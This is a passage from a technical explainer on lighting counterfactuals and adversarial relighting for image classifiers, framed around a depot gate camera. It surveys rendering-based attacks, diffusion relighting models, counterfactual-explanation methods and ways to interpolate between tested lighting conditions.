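The chain rule gives the same two slopes. The margin changes by 10 per unit of b, and b changes by 0.3 per unit of sun, so the slope for the sun is 10 × 0.3 = 3. The slope for the sky is 10 × 0.3 from the bright patch minus 10 × 0.2 from the dark patch, which is 1. The margin is thus three times as sensitive to sunlight as to skylight. With the sky unchanged, the decision flips when the sun falls to two thirds of its noon strength. If both can change, the smallest change that flips the decision (by squared distance) cuts the sun by 30% and the sky by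 10%. This darkens both patches, as would happen towards evening, whereas the earlier search over pixels darkened one patch and brightened the other.

In the best-known example from Liu and colleagues, the network ResNet-101 labelled a picture of a T-shirt "T-shirt" with a probability of 86%. Under the light that the search found, it gave the same shirt a 28% probability of being a "miniskirt" and 21% of being a "T-shirt". The difference between two labels' scores is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the margin in favour of "T-shirt" fell from at least 1.8 to about −0.29, which narrowly changed the decision.

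An operator could not make sense of an explanation made up of 147 weights. Liu and colleagues also ran the search with a standard model of daylight, which has only three numbers: two angles for the sun's position and one for the haziness of the air. They still found skies that changed the label, though with less success because they had fewer numbers to vary. This search is more useful for the depot because its result could be put in a sentence such as "the label would have been 'van' with the sun higher and the air clearer".

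The effect of light also carried over from one camera angle to another. Lighting that the search tuned on a single view of an object changed the label in 29.4% of the views not used for tuning, and lighting tuned on five views changed it in 64.2%. When the search changed the object's shape instead, the figures were only 0.6% and 3.6%. A van that is mislabelled in bad light may therefore stay mislabelled as it moves.

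The renderer is fast because it leaves out much of the physics of light. It treats every surface as matte, models only one bounce of light, and omits the shadows that objects cast on one another. At the gate, this would remove the reflection on the windscreen and the shadow of the gatepost, either of which could have caused the wrong label.

Liu and colleagues tested whether their computed light resembles real light by training a small network in three ways and testing each version on 500 real photographs of oranges lit by projector patterns. Ordinary training gave an accuracy of 4.6%. Adding 100 rendered images under random light raised it to 40.4%, and adding 100 under the lights that the search had found raised it to 65.8%. The rendered light evidently resembles real light closely enough for training on it to improve accuracy on real photographs. But the test included only one kind of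 fruit, so a network that had merely become more likely to answer "orange" would also have improved, although accuracy on a standard test with 100 classes stayed at about 77% in all three cases.

Few researchers have taken this approach. In *RenderBender*, Hull, Wang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 28 works on attacks that use differentiable rendering and found that 15 changed the texture of objects but only two changed the light. They blame a lack of tools for controlling light realistically across a whole scene.

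### Relighting a photograph

An operator at the gate has a photograph but no three-dimensional model of the gate. Different combinations of surface and light could produce the same photograph, because each pixel value mixes the two. A relighting model fills in the missing information with a guess based on its training images. Recent relighting models are diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The original photograph and a description of the new light guide this process.

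Light from separate sources adds up, and this physical law helps a great deal with the training. If a scene has two lamps, the light reaching the camera with both on is the sum of what reaches it with each lamp on alone. This holds for shadows, reflections and light that bounces around the room, as long as pixel values are proportional to light and the camera has not yet applied tone mapping. In symbols, the picture is T × L, where L lists the strengths of the lights and T is a table of how much each light contributes to each pixel. For the toy scene, T has four entries: 0.3 and 0.3 for the bright patch, and 0 and 0.2 for the dark one. T depends on the shapes, materials and camera position, so changing only the light means changing L and keeping T the same.

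Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2025), in *Scaling In-the-Wild Training for Diffusion-Based Illumination Harmonization and Editing*, built this law into the training of their model, IC-Light. They used more than ten million images. About six million were photographs, each paired with an altered version that had artificial shading and shadows. Another four million were renderings, and a smaller number came from light stages, which are rigs that photograph an object under one lamp at a time. They randomly split the light around an object into two parts and had the model predict the object's appearance under each part and under both together. They penalised the model when the first two predictions did not combine to match the third.

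Without this penalty, the model changed the colours of objects along with the light, and differences between red and blue sometimes vanished. On 50,000 rendered test images, the penalty reduced the typical pixel error from about 10% to about 7% of the full range (a rise in peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, from 20.3 to 23.7 decibels).

The penalty does not guarantee a correct picture. A model that always rendered a white van as grey would still satisfy the law, since its images of the grey van would add up correctly. Zhang and colleagues warn that diffusion models tend to alter fine details, partly because the process is random and partly because the model compresses and then reconstructs the image.

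Magar, Hertz and colleagues (2025), in *LightLab*, used the additivity of light to get more out of a small number of real photographs. They put phones on tripods and photographed 600 scenes twice, once with a lamp off and once with it on. Subtracting the first picture from the second leaves only the lamp's own light. They could then compute the scene with the lamp at any strength and in any colour:

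new picture = α × (lamp off) + γ × (lamp's light) × (colour)

Here α scales the rest of the light in the room and γ scales the lamp. Each pair gave 60 training pictures in this way, about 36,000 in all, and the group added roughly 600,000 pictures from rendered rooms. They tested the models on switching a lamp on or off in held-out pairs of real photographs. The model trained only on renderings reached a PSNR of 20.7, the one trained only on real pairs reached 22.9, and the one trained on both reached 23.2. Training on a few hundred real pairs therefore gave better results than training on a much larger number of renderings.

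IC-Light reached only 12.2 on the same test, a typical pixel error of about 25%. The comparison puts IC-Light at a disadvantage, because Magar and colleagues had to adapt it to a task it was not designed for. The result still shows that a relighting model can do well on one kind of change and badly on another.

They also had to decide how to set the imaginary camera's exposure. If they adjusted it separately for each picture, a lamp that was being turned up seemed to stay the same while the room around it grew darker. If they used one exposure for the whole series, the lamp grew brighter as expected. The finished model offers both settings. A depot whose camera adjusts exposure automatically needs the first, because it produces pictures closer to those its classifier will receive, even though the second looks more natural to a person.

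LightLab is better suited to simulating the floodlight than the dusk. Its training pairs show lamps being switched on and off, mostly indoors, and include no changes in daylight. When Magar and colleagues removed all the surrounding light from outdoor pictures, the sky came out too dark. Their model also lit candles as if they were tube lights. For indoor scenes, *LuxRemix* (2026) describes a system that goes further by splitting a room's light into a separate picture for each lamp, which a user can then remix.

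Erel, Dabral and colleagues (2025), in *PractiLight*, argue that the heavy retraining behind such models damages what the image generator had already learned. They instead train a small add-on with 4,000 simple renderings and use the outlines of the original picture to keep the objects' shapes intact. In their comparisons, people strongly preferred the results for preserving the picture's content. However, the method works on pictures the generator itself made, so it would not directly help with a photograph from the gate.

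### Searching for the worst light

In *When Lighting Deceives*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) present the Illumination Transformation Attack, which uses IC-Light, a renderer built by another group, to search for lighting that makes a classifier fail. They chose 300 clear photographs of 30 kinds of object and tested four versions of CLIP, which classified images by picking the closest of 80 written labels.

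Three soft spots represent the light. Each has a horizontal and a vertical position, a strength and a radius, so the search varies twelve numbers. A spot is brightest at its centre and fades outwards along a bell curve. The sum of the three spots is a light map, which IC-Light uses to relight the photograph. The positions are in the picture rather than the room, so a harmful setting does not directly show how to move a lamp.

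Gradients are hard to pass back through IC-Light's many noise-removal steps, so the group used an evolutionary search called CMA-ES. It draws 20 settings at random, relights the photograph with each, and runs the classifier on the results. It then shifts its sampling range towards the settings that scored best and draws another 20. This continues for up to 200 rounds, or 4,000 versions of one photograph. A setting scores well if it gives the correct label a low probability, with small penalties for pictures that look very different from the original and for spots that lie close together.

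| Classifier | Accuracy on the untouched photographs | Under random relighting | Under the worst light found |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 71% | 46% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 81% | 64% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 67% | 51% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 93% | 84% |

With 300 photographs, chance could move a figure such as 71% by about five points either way, so the losses under random relighting are real for every model except perhaps EVA-CLIP, which dropped only five points. The differences between some of the models are less certain. OpenAI CLIP has the lowest accuracy under random relighting, but it also started lowest. If relighting corrected no earlier mistakes, OpenAI CLIP kept about 72% of its correct labels and OpenCLIP about 73%, a difference small enough to be chance. Ruiz and colleagues count only initial successes so that differences in starting accuracy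 don't distort the comparison.

EVA-CLIP, the largest of the four models, lost the least accuracy. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models may resist better, but the evidence is weak because there are only four models and they also differ in their training. Pictures made to fool OpenAI CLIP also misled LLaVA-1.6, a model that answers questions about images. Its correct answers fell from 64% on the originals to 50% with random relighting and 43% with the worst lighting.

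### How much of the loss is due to the light

The relit pictures show different light, but IC-Light has also redrawn every pixel. The published accuracies do not separate the effects of these two changes, because the group compared the relit pictures only with the originals.

Ratings from GPT-4o, a general AI model, give some reason to suspect the redrawing. On a four-point scale of how natural the pictures looked, the originals scored 3.65, the randomly relit pictures between 2.24 and 2.56, and the pictures with the worst light between 2.11 and 2.17. Most of the fall therefore happened before any search for harmful light began. People did not rate the pictures, and GPT-4o's ratings seem rough. Random light does not depend on the classifier, so its four scores should be similar, yet they span 0.32 points. For three of the four classifiers, the drop from random to worst light is smaller than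 that, at 0.09 to 0.31 points.

Two other results suggest that bad redrawing does not fully explain the errors. EVA-CLIP still labelled 93% of the randomly relit pictures correctly, so the objects must have remained recognisable in nearly all of them. For OpenCLIP, pictures from an older attack that only adds shadows received the same low naturalness rating, 2.11, as those under the worst light, but the model labelled 84% of them correctly instead of 46%. An unnatural look is therefore not enough to explain the errors. Neither result is decisive, because small flaws that don't affect EVA-CLIP may still mislead a weaker classifier, and shadows leave much of a photograph unchanged.

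Relighting each photograph to its own original light would largely separate the effect of the light from that of the redrawing. A perfect relighting model would return the same picture, so any loss of accuracy would come from the relighting model's errors. If OpenCLIP labelled 95% of these pictures correctly, the redrawing would account for 2 of the 26 points lost under random relighting, and the light for the other 24. If it labelled only 75% correctly, the redrawing would account for 22 points and the light for 4.

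The control is hard to run with the three spots because they cannot describe the light in an ordinary photograph. It is easy with LightLab because its settings are changes relative to the original, and a user can set them to zero. An operator's software could run the same check on every photograph before showing a lighting counterfactual. If relighting the dusk photograph to match its original light already changes the classifier's output from "car" to "van", the software should not report that more light would have helped.

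Searching for the most harmful light requires a stricter control, because a search through 4,000 pictures will find the most harmful flaws in the redrawing just as readily. A fair comparison is an equally long search that keeps the original light and varies only the random noise inside the diffusion model. Even then, some flaws may appear only under unusual light, for example when the model has to invent the dark side of an object. Detecting those flaws requires real photographs taken in that light.

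### Typical light and the worst light

Random relighting estimates how often the label would change, while the search for the worst light looks for any light that would change it. Suppose the strengths of sun and sky in the toy scene vary independently between 70% and 100% of their noon values. The margin, 3s + k − 3, falls below zero for only about 7% of the combinations. The search would still find a failure, because the margin is −0.2 when both strengths are at 70%. Reporting only the search result would make the classifier look very unreliable in light that it handles correctly about 93% of the time.

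An operator deciding how far to rely on the labels this evening needs the typical figure, which depends on which lights were tested. Three soft spots in random places do not represent evenings at a depot, where the sun always sets on the same side and the floodlight never moves, so the 71% for OpenCLIP does not estimate its accuracy at any real gate. A better estimate would draw the lights from a record of the gate's own conditions, weighted by how often each occurs.

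Finding the worst lighting is useful when that lighting can occur and a person can recognise it. If the search over sun positions shows that a low sun behind the van changes the label, the operator can watch for it, and the depot can move the camera. The result matters even more where someone might arrange the light on purpose, such as to get an unauthorised vehicle through the gate.

A search may miss the most harmful lighting, so finding no failures does not prove that the classifier is safe. When Liu and colleagues varied the number of spots of light, two spots impaired the classifier more than the three used in their main experiment. Perhaps the third spot did not help because every spot had to be at least half strength, so the search could not turn one off.

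### What pairs of real photographs add

When a scene is photographed in two different lights, the second photograph shows what a relighting model should produce from the first. Magar and colleagues used such pairs to measure how closely the relit pixels matched the real ones. For a lighting counterfactual, it is more relevant whether the classifier's label changes in the same way, since Magar and colleagues note that the usual pixel measures barely change with small shadows and reflections, and a classifier may depend on those. A tester would relight the first photograph of each pair to match the second, run the classifier on both the real and the relit version, and count how often the labels agree. Leclerc and colleagues obtained their 85% figure this way for the position of objects.

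Pairs can also make the relighting model unnecessary. Suppose the operator's camera photographs the parked van at dusk with the floodlight off and again with it on, and software saves the raw values at the same exposure. The difference between the pictures is the floodlight's contribution. In the toy scene, the sun has gone and the margin is −2. If the floodlight adds 0.4 to the bright patch and 0.1 to the dark one, then running it at a fraction γ of its full power gives

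m = −2 + 3γ

The label changes to "van" at two thirds of full power. This lighting counterfactual is computed from two real pictures, with correct shadows and reflections and no guess about the van's shape. The software has to apply the camera's usual exposure and tone mapping to each computed picture before the classifier runs on it, or the result will not apply to the depot's camera.

Nobody can control sunlight, but a camera can photograph a parked van every ten minutes from noon until dark. The classifier's labels for these photographs show directly when its output changes, including the effects of noise and automatic exposure. They apply only to that van in that day's weather, and someone has to take the photographs before the operator needs the results.

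## Generating an image that the classifier would label differently

A person using a photometric edit or a relighting model decides in advance to change the light. Other methods start with only a photograph and a target label, and an algorithm finds a change that produces that label. Given the dusk photograph and the label "van", the algorithm might return a brighter scene, or a van with a taller roof or a cleaner windscreen. This kind of search can reveal causes that nobody thought to test, but it can identify lighting as a cause only if its designers allow the lighting to change.

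### Copying regions from another photograph

*Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) uses a second photograph that the classifier already gives the wanted label, instead of generating a new picture. Its algorithm copies parts of the second photograph into the first. The early layers of the network turn each photograph into a grid of cells, each holding a list of numbers that describes one region, and the later layers turn the grid into scores. The algorithm tries replacing each cell of the first grid with each cell of the second, and keeps the swap that most raises the wanted label's score. It repeats this until the label changes. With grids of 16 by 16 cells, it tries 65,536 pairs in the first round alone.

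An operator can read the result as "if this part had looked like that part, the label would have been 'van'". Every region comes from a real photograph, but a region copied from a noon photograph keeps the noon light. If a sunlit windscreen changes the label, the cause may be the shape of the windscreen or the sunlight on it. The algorithm is also designed to make as few swaps as possible, so it is unlikely to replace the whole scene, which a change of light would require.

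### Why gradient steps on raw pixels produce noise

A more direct method is to calculate how a slight change to each pixel would affect the score for the desired label, change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score, and repeat. Attackers use the same calculation to make adversarial examples. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains almost 200,000 values, so changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the score.

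Suppose the toy classifier had also picked up a sensitivity to a faint chequered pattern of lighter and darker pixels. If *q* is the strength of the pattern, the margin in favour of "van" might be

m = 10(b − d) − 3 + 500q

The dusk image, with b = 0.3, d = 0.2 and no pattern, has a margin of −2. A pattern of strength 0.004, about one grey level out of 256, would bring the margin to zero. Gradient ascent changes each variable in proportion to its effect on the score, so more than 99% of the improvement would come from the pattern. The label would change to "van" while the picture still looked like dusk, and the operator would learn nothing useful.

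A generative model limits the search to images that look like photographs. It learns from real images to turn a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. If the real images contain no chequered pattern, the model should have no code that produces one.

### Gradient ascent in a latent space

*Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) presents the simplest algorithm of this kind. It uses an encoder E that turns an image into a code, a generator G that turns a code into an image, and the classifier's score f for the target class.

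1. Encode the photograph x as z = E(x).
2. Decode z and run the classifier on the picture, which gives f(G(z)). If this exceeds the target score, stop and return G(z).
3. Otherwise, replace z with z + η∇f(G(z)) and go back to step 2.

The gradient ∇f(G(z)) lists how fast the score rises with each number in the code, and η sets the step size. The computer finds the gradient with the chain rule, working back through the classifier and then the generator. Unlike the search by Wachter and colleagues, this one has no distance term and no λ to tune. The result stays near the original only because the search starts there and stops as soon as it reaches the target. A limit on the number of rounds ends the search if it never reaches the target.

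Imagine a toy generator with a code of two numbers. The first, z₁, adds sunlight to the dusk scene, and the second, z₂, makes the van's paint paler. To keep the sums simple, let b = 0.3 + 0.3z₁ + 0.1z₂, while d stays at 0.2. The margin, now without the chequered pattern, is

m = −2 + 3z₁ + z₂

With η = 0.1, each round adds 0.3 to z₁ and 0.1 to z₂, which raises the margin by 1. After three rounds the margin is 1.0 and the label is "van". The image now shows a sunnier scene and a paler van. Increasing the sunlight alone would have changed the label once z₁ passed two thirds, but gradient ascent changes every variable that affects the margin.

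Goldwasser and Hooker tried the algorithm on a handwritten 6 that a network had labelled "0". The network gave "6" a probability of 0.15 on the original image and 0.70 after 1,000 steps. However, encoding and decoding the image had raised the probability to 0.27 before the search changed anything, so more than a fifth of the rise came from imperfect reconstruction. Comparing the counterfactual with the decoded original, as suggested earlier for relighting models, corrects for this. The problem also affects larger pictures. When Goldwasser and Hooker used StyleGAN3, a generator of realistic images, on photographs of faces, some reconstructions altered the person's profile, eyes or hair.

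### Guiding a diffusion model

Many later methods use diffusion models. According to Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *MaskDiME*, the first was DiME, which Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie published in 2022. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, developed a related algorithm in the same year:

1. Add random noise to the photograph, up to the halfway point of a scale of 200 noise levels. This hides fine detail but leaves traces of the original picture.
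2. Use the diffusion model to estimate the clean image underneath the noise.
3. Run the classifier on this estimate. Calculate one gradient that raises the probability of the wanted label and another that measures how the distance from the original photograph grows.
4. Remove a little noise, and shift the result along the first gradient and against the second.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no noise remains.

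Before scaling, the shift in step 4 is

0.1 × (classifier gradient ÷ its length) − 0.15 × (distance gradient ÷ its length)

Dividing each gradient by its length lets the same two weights work for different photographs and classifiers. The distance is the sum of the absolute changes in pixel values.

Step 2 is necessary because ordinary classifiers learn from clean images and perform badly on noisy ones. DiME obtains its clean image by running a whole denoising sequence at every step, which is slow. It also adds a perceptual term that penalises changes in structure and appearance. It tries three increasing weights for the classifier's term, much as Wachter and colleagues raise λ.

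A diffusion model does not fully prevent adversarial changes. When Augustin and colleagues applied their algorithm to an ordinary classifier, the label changed but the picture hardly did. So they added a second classifier, trained to resist attacks, whose gradients correspond to more recognisable features. They rotated its gradient to within a fixed angle of the first classifier's gradient, and kept that angle below 90 degrees so that a small step in the resulting direction still raises the first classifier's score. However, some of the changes in the picture then come from a classifier that the operator does not use.

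### How penalties and masks rule out a change of light

A change of light alters nearly every pixel, so it incurs a large distance penalty. Goldwasser and Hooker argue that a penalty for changing many pixels would make such a counterfactual impossible to find. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 gives an average absolute change of 0.1, whereas changing 5% of the pixels by 0.5 gives 0.025. The local edit's penalty is a quarter as large, but a search may still choose the global edit if it raises the score enough.

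A mask is stricter because it prevents changes outside a chosen area. At each step, MaskDiME calculates how strongly each pixel affects the classifier's loss and selects the top 5% for edits to smiles, or the top 10% for other tasks. For the clean image, it uses a smaller selection from these pixels. It then widens both areas slightly and restores the original photograph everywhere else. If the selected pixels were scattered, the widened areas could in principle cover much of the picture, so MaskDiME does not rule out a broad change. But it is designed to keep edits local, and most of the depot scene would probably stay dark.

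*FiRe* closes this loophole. It keeps the noise at a single level and refines the picture up to 15 times, stopping when the wanted label reaches a probability of 0.85. Each time, it selects between 5% and 20% of the pixels, depending on the task, and keeps only the largest connected patch. It then widens and softens the edge of the patch and copies the original photograph outside it. This could brighten the windscreen, as a torch might, but not the sky, the road and the van together. *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also keeps one connected area and copies every pixel outside it exactly.

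These methods almost always find a local edit that changes the classifier's label. Guo and colleagues tested MaskDiME on a classifier that labels street scenes "forward" or "slow down", and MaskDiME changed the label in 100% of cases. If redrawing a windscreen changes the label of a dusk picture, that is therefore little evidence that the light did not cause the original label.

Bender and colleagues came closer to testing lighting. They drew squares on plain backgrounds and trained a network to judge the square's brightness. In the training images, the background's brightness was correlated with the square's, and the network learned to rely on the background instead. A good counterfactual should therefore change the brightness of most of the picture. DiME changed the label for only 31.9% of the images, never mainly by changing the background. ACE, another diffusion-based method, changed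 3.4% of the labels. Bender and colleagues' own method, SCE, changed 100%, usually by changing the background.

SCE also penalises pixel changes and restores parts of the original picture, yet it succeeds. A penalty therefore doesn't make it impossible to change the label, though a mask of limited size can. The other methods probably failed for another reason. SCE follows the gradient of a smoothed copy of the classifier, and without the smoothing it changed only 2% of the labels. The original classifier apparently has flat regions where its gradient gives the search no useful direction.

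### Changing a factor that has a name

Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, let the user choose what to change. Inside their generator, C-VCE, one layer predicts named attributes of a face, such as "smiling" or "young", and the user can switch any of them on or off. At each step the model estimates the noise twice, once with the user's setting and once with its own prediction, and exaggerates the difference:

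noise estimate = (1 + w) × (with the user's setting) − w × (with its own prediction)

With w set to 3, C-VCE changed the label in 97.9% of cases in a test on smiles, compared with 99.8% for a version of the method by Augustin and colleagues. C-VCE's average pixel change was about 31% smaller.

A "daylight" switch would suit the depot, but C-VCE would need two changes to provide one. It also uses a mask, which limits the edit to pixels that strongly influence the chosen attribute, and that mask would have to cover the whole scene. The training photographs would also need to show every kind of vehicle in every kind of light. When Oueslati and colleagues tried to add beards to women, who almost never have them in the training data, C-VCE succeeded in only 1.3% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the other method. Similarly, if the training photographs showed vans only by day, asking for a van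 at dusk might barely change the image.

Goldwasser and Hooker name the changes after the search by training a simple predictor for each attribute and reporting how much its output differs between the original and the counterfactual. This gives the operator a written list to read alongside the picture, but the list can include only labelled attributes. Their data had no label for hair length, so changes in length tended to show up as "wavy hair". If a depot's data had no label for lighting, a brighter scene might be listed as "white van".

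They also suggest restricting each step of the search to the latent directions that correspond to labelled attributes. They did not test this idea, but it would suit lighting. In the toy generator, allowing only z₁ to change raises the margin by 0.9 per round, from −2 to −1.1, −0.2 and then 0.7, and the label changes to "van" while the paint stays the same. Like the search with a differentiable renderer, this one varies the light, but it needs no three-dimensional model of the gate. It does need a "sunlight" direction that changes only the sunlight, and a direction learned from photographs may change other things too.

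### How researchers measure success

The most basic measure is the flip rate, the share of images for which the method gets the classifier to give the intended label. Researchers measure realism with the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. For faces, they measure closeness by comparing the original and the counterfactual with a face-recognition network, which gives a score of 1 for a perfect match. They also count how many facial attributes changed.

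The following results are for adding or removing smiles in a collection of celebrity portraits.

| Method | Flip rate | FID | Face similarity | Attributes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 97.0% | 18.1 | 0.67 | 2.63 |
| MaskDiME | 99.4% | 2.51 | 0.94 | 1.41 |
| *FiRe* | 99.9% | 1.98 | 0.93 | 1.22 |
| CLEAR | 99.6% | 2.18 | 0.94 | 1.30 |

The three methods from 2026 score much better than DiME, but the measures are biased towards them. A method that copies most of the original photograph gets good scores for closeness, and its FID falls because the copied pixels are real. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this bias and also report a stricter version of FID, which compares counterfactuals made from half of the photographs with the other half. On that version, DiME's score is about one and a half times MaskDiME's (27.7 against 18.1), rather than seven times. Some of this difference may come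 from using fewer images, which tends to raise every score. Even so, a perfect picture of the same van at noon would score badly on any measure that rewards unchanged pixels.

The flip rate has a different weakness because it counts adversarial changes as successes. Bender and colleagues check for these by training a new network to imitate the classifier and testing whether each counterfactual also changes the new network's label. In one experiment, they added a tag to the corner of portraits so that its presence correlated with smiling. DiME changed 88.5% of the classifier's labels, but only 12.4% of those changes also changed the new network's label. SCE changed 94.0%, and all of those changes also changed the new network's label.

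Diversity is harder to measure. Guo and colleagues ran each method five times with different random noise and measured how much the results differed. DiME scored 0.214 and MaskDiME 0.040, but they attribute DiME's higher score largely to irrelevant changes in the background. Bender and colleagues instead compare which attributes changed in two counterfactuals of the same photograph. This is closer to what an operator needs, because counterfactuals that differ only in the background do not offer different explanations.

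### Changes that the classifier may not have used

The main objection to all these pictures is that the classifier may have responded to only part of the change. The toy search produced z₁ = 0.9 and z₂ = 0.3, a sunnier scene with a paler van. Restoring the original paint leaves a margin of 0.7, so the label is still "van", but restoring the original light lowers the margin to −1.7 and returns the label to "car". The added sunlight was therefore necessary and the paler paint was not, but a viewer can't tell this from the picture alone. Real codes contain hundreds of numbers, and each may affect several visible features, so undoing one part of the change is much harder. A relighting model could help by returning the counterfactual scene to its original light.

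Learned correlations make the problem worse. In one example from Bender and colleagues, the label "blond" disappears when the hair gets darker, and also when the person gains a beard. The classifier may have associated blond hair with women. But a generator trained on similar portraits may have learned the same association and changed other features when it added the beard.

The generator can also add detail that has no effect on the label. The classifier's gradient may push the picture in one direction while the generator's update, which makes the picture look natural, pushes it in another. Zeng and colleagues found that such conflicts were frequent and became more common towards the end of the process. Keeping the full gradient changed 99.7% of labels and an average of 2.16 attributes. Removing the part that opposed the generator's update changed 95.6% of labels and 1.63 attributes. CLEAR,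 which removes only some of that part, changed 99.6% of labels and 1.30 attributes. The classifier was the same each time, so the differences came from how the designers combined the two updates.

Bender and colleagues respond with the three requirements mentioned earlier. Fidelity means the change is plausible, strongly affects the classifier's output, and does not rely on a quirk that a retrained copy would not share. Understandability means only a few meaningful features change. Sufficiency means the user gets enough different counterfactuals to act on. They argue that a poor-quality image that correctly shows what the classifier uses is better than a beautiful one that does not.

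Their account of understandability is promising for lighting, because "the sun is lower" is one meaningful change even though it alters nearly every pixel. SCE does not fully put this into practice, since it still penalises changes pixel by pixel. Its approach to sufficiency is more directly useful, because after finding one counterfactual it blocks that change and searches again. At the depot, if the first result had a taller roof, the second search would have to change something else, possibly the light.

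To test whether the results were useful, the group simulated a user who knew the correct answers and used the counterfactuals to correct the training data. On the squares, retraining with SCE's counterfactuals removed 93.4% of the classifier's errors, compared with 9.3% for DiME's. A real operator would not know all the correct answers, so these figures show how much information the counterfactuals contain, not how well people would use it.

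Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, reply to the objection in a different way, by starting from the classifier's own features. The last layer of a typical classifier calculates each score as a weighted sum of features, so in the space of these features the boundary between two classes is flat. Their method, Mirror-CFE, treats the boundary as a mirror. It moves the photograph's features straight towards the boundary and out the other side, and a trained generator turns each point on the way into a picture. If the starting margin is m, the margin after moving a fraction k of the way to the reflection is

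(1 − 2k) × m

For the dusk van, with m = −2, the features reach the boundary at k = 0.5 and have a margin of +2 at k = 1. The classifier, not the generator, defines this path. The group can also check how closely the finished picture's features match the intended ones.

But the pictures still depend on a generator. The classifier's final features had too little fine detail to produce sharp images, so Chowdhury and colleagues also passed detail from the earlier layers to the generator. Some of the realism therefore comes from information that never reached the last layer.

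Adversarial changes can also remain in the counterfactuals. The group blurred each counterfactual slightly to remove faint patterns and ran the classifier again. On handwritten digits, 99% of the first pictures past the boundary kept the new label, compared with 79% for the best earlier method that had changed every label. The figure was also 99% on small pictures of clothing, but the researchers judged by eye that most of their selected clothing examples were adversarial. The blur test evidently misses some changes that a person would not find meaningful.

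Mirror-CFE also uses a mask, based on an attribution map, to limit where the image can change. Without the mask, the changes spread across the whole image. Chowdhury and colleagues prefer the local edits, which is sensible when a face should stay the same apart from an open mouth. For the dusk photograph, the mask could hide the change that the operator needs to see.

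## Predicting the response without testing every condition

The methods so far all produce a changed image and run the classifier on it, so they cover only the conditions that someone chose to test. The operator at the depot gate may want to know what the classifier would do in light that nobody has photographed, or across a range of lighting. Software can estimate this from the slope of the margin, from nearby tested conditions or from past accuracy in similar light. Sometimes it can also prove that the label will not change.

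### Following the slope of the margin

The derivative of the margin is the rate at which it changes with a condition such as brightness. A single backward pass through the network, the calculation used in training, gives the rate for every pixel. To get the rate for a gain, the software multiplies each pixel's rate by the pixel's value and adds up the products. The toy classifier's rates are 10 for the bright patch (value 0.6) and −10 for the dark one (value 0.2), so its rate for a gain is 10 × 0.6 − 10 × 0.2 = 4.

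A first-order prediction assumes that the slope stays the same:

predicted margin = current margin + slope × change in the condition

The current margin is 1.0, so the predicted margin reaches zero when the gain falls by a quarter, to 0.75. This prediction is exact because the response curve is straight between gains of 1 and 0.75. For brightening, the same formula predicts that the margin will keep rising indefinitely, but the decision flips at a gain of 3.5, well after the bright patch has clipped.

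The two rates cancel for an offset, so to first order, no offset should have any effect. This prediction is wrong because clipping makes the decision flip at an offset of 0.5.

The prediction can fail even without clipping, as it does for gamma. The slope at a gamma of 1 is about 0.15, which gives a predicted margin of 1.15 at a gamma of 2, but the true margin is 0.2. The starting point is near the margin's peak, where the curve is almost flat, so the slope there is a poor guide to how quickly the margin falls on either side. Including the rate at which the slope changes gives much better but still rough estimates of the flip points, 1.79 and 0.30, compared with true values of about 2.17 and 0.42.

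Many real networks consist largely of ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Under a gain or offset, the response curve of such a network consists of straight pieces and can bend wherever a neuron switches on or off. The slope is exact up to the next bend, but it doesn't indicate how far away that bend is. The search with a differentiable renderer, described earlier, therefore recalculates the slope after every small step. An operator could use the slope to learn whether a little more sun would help more than a little more skylight, but it isn't a reliable way to predict the label an hour from now.

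### Interpolating between tested conditions

Interpolation estimates the response to an untested condition from measurements on both sides of it. If the margin is 1.0 at one brightness and 0.6 at another, a straight line between them gives 0.8 halfway. This works well when the curve is smooth and the tests are close together.

Linear interpolation works badly when the curve drops suddenly. In the toy example, the margin is 1.0 at an offset of 0 and −1.0 at an offset of 0.6, so a straight line predicts that the classification changes at 0.3. The true curve is flat until 0.4 and crosses zero at 0.5. One more test at 0.3 would expose the mistake. A dip between two tests that both look safe is more dangerous, because nothing prompts anyone to test further.

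Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, found such a case in networks that steer a simulated car from camera images. At each position on the road, they took one picture in clear conditions and one in fog, at night or in low sun. They then blended the two:

blended picture = clear picture + s × (other picture − clear picture)

The blend level s runs from 0 (clear) to 1 (the full condition). Each blend's score is the average size of the steering shift along the route, relative to the clear picture, divided by the largest shift that would keep the car in its lane. A score above 1 is therefore a failure.

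The steering of one network, trained only in clear conditions, could shift more at an intermediate strength of low sun or fog than at full strength. On an urban road, the shift was 0.37 in full low sun, well within the limit, but 1.87 at strength s = 0.60. A straight line between s = 0 and s = 1 would have predicted 0.22 there. In fog, the shift was 0.69 at full strength but 1.01 at s = 0.41.

These peaks show that tests at both ends of the range can miss a much larger error in between. VLM-RobustBench pointed to the same risk for models that answer questions about images. The peaks don't explain why the car left its lane on every lap in fog and low sun, although Ghalan and colleagues use them that way. Those laps used the full-strength conditions, where the average shift was within the limit.

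A blend can also misrepresent intermediate light. Blending raw pixel values is exact for the floodlight in the earlier example, but blending a noon picture with an evening one gives two faint shadows of the gatepost, whereas the real sun casts a single shadow that moves.

ExactLine, a method Sotoudeh and Thakur published in 2019, finds every point at which the label changes on the straight line between two images. It works for ReLU networks because the margins between class scores along that line are made up of a finite number of straight segments, so simple arithmetic gives the exact location of each change. Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026) compare their own method with ExactLine in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*.

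### Accuracy in one kind of light

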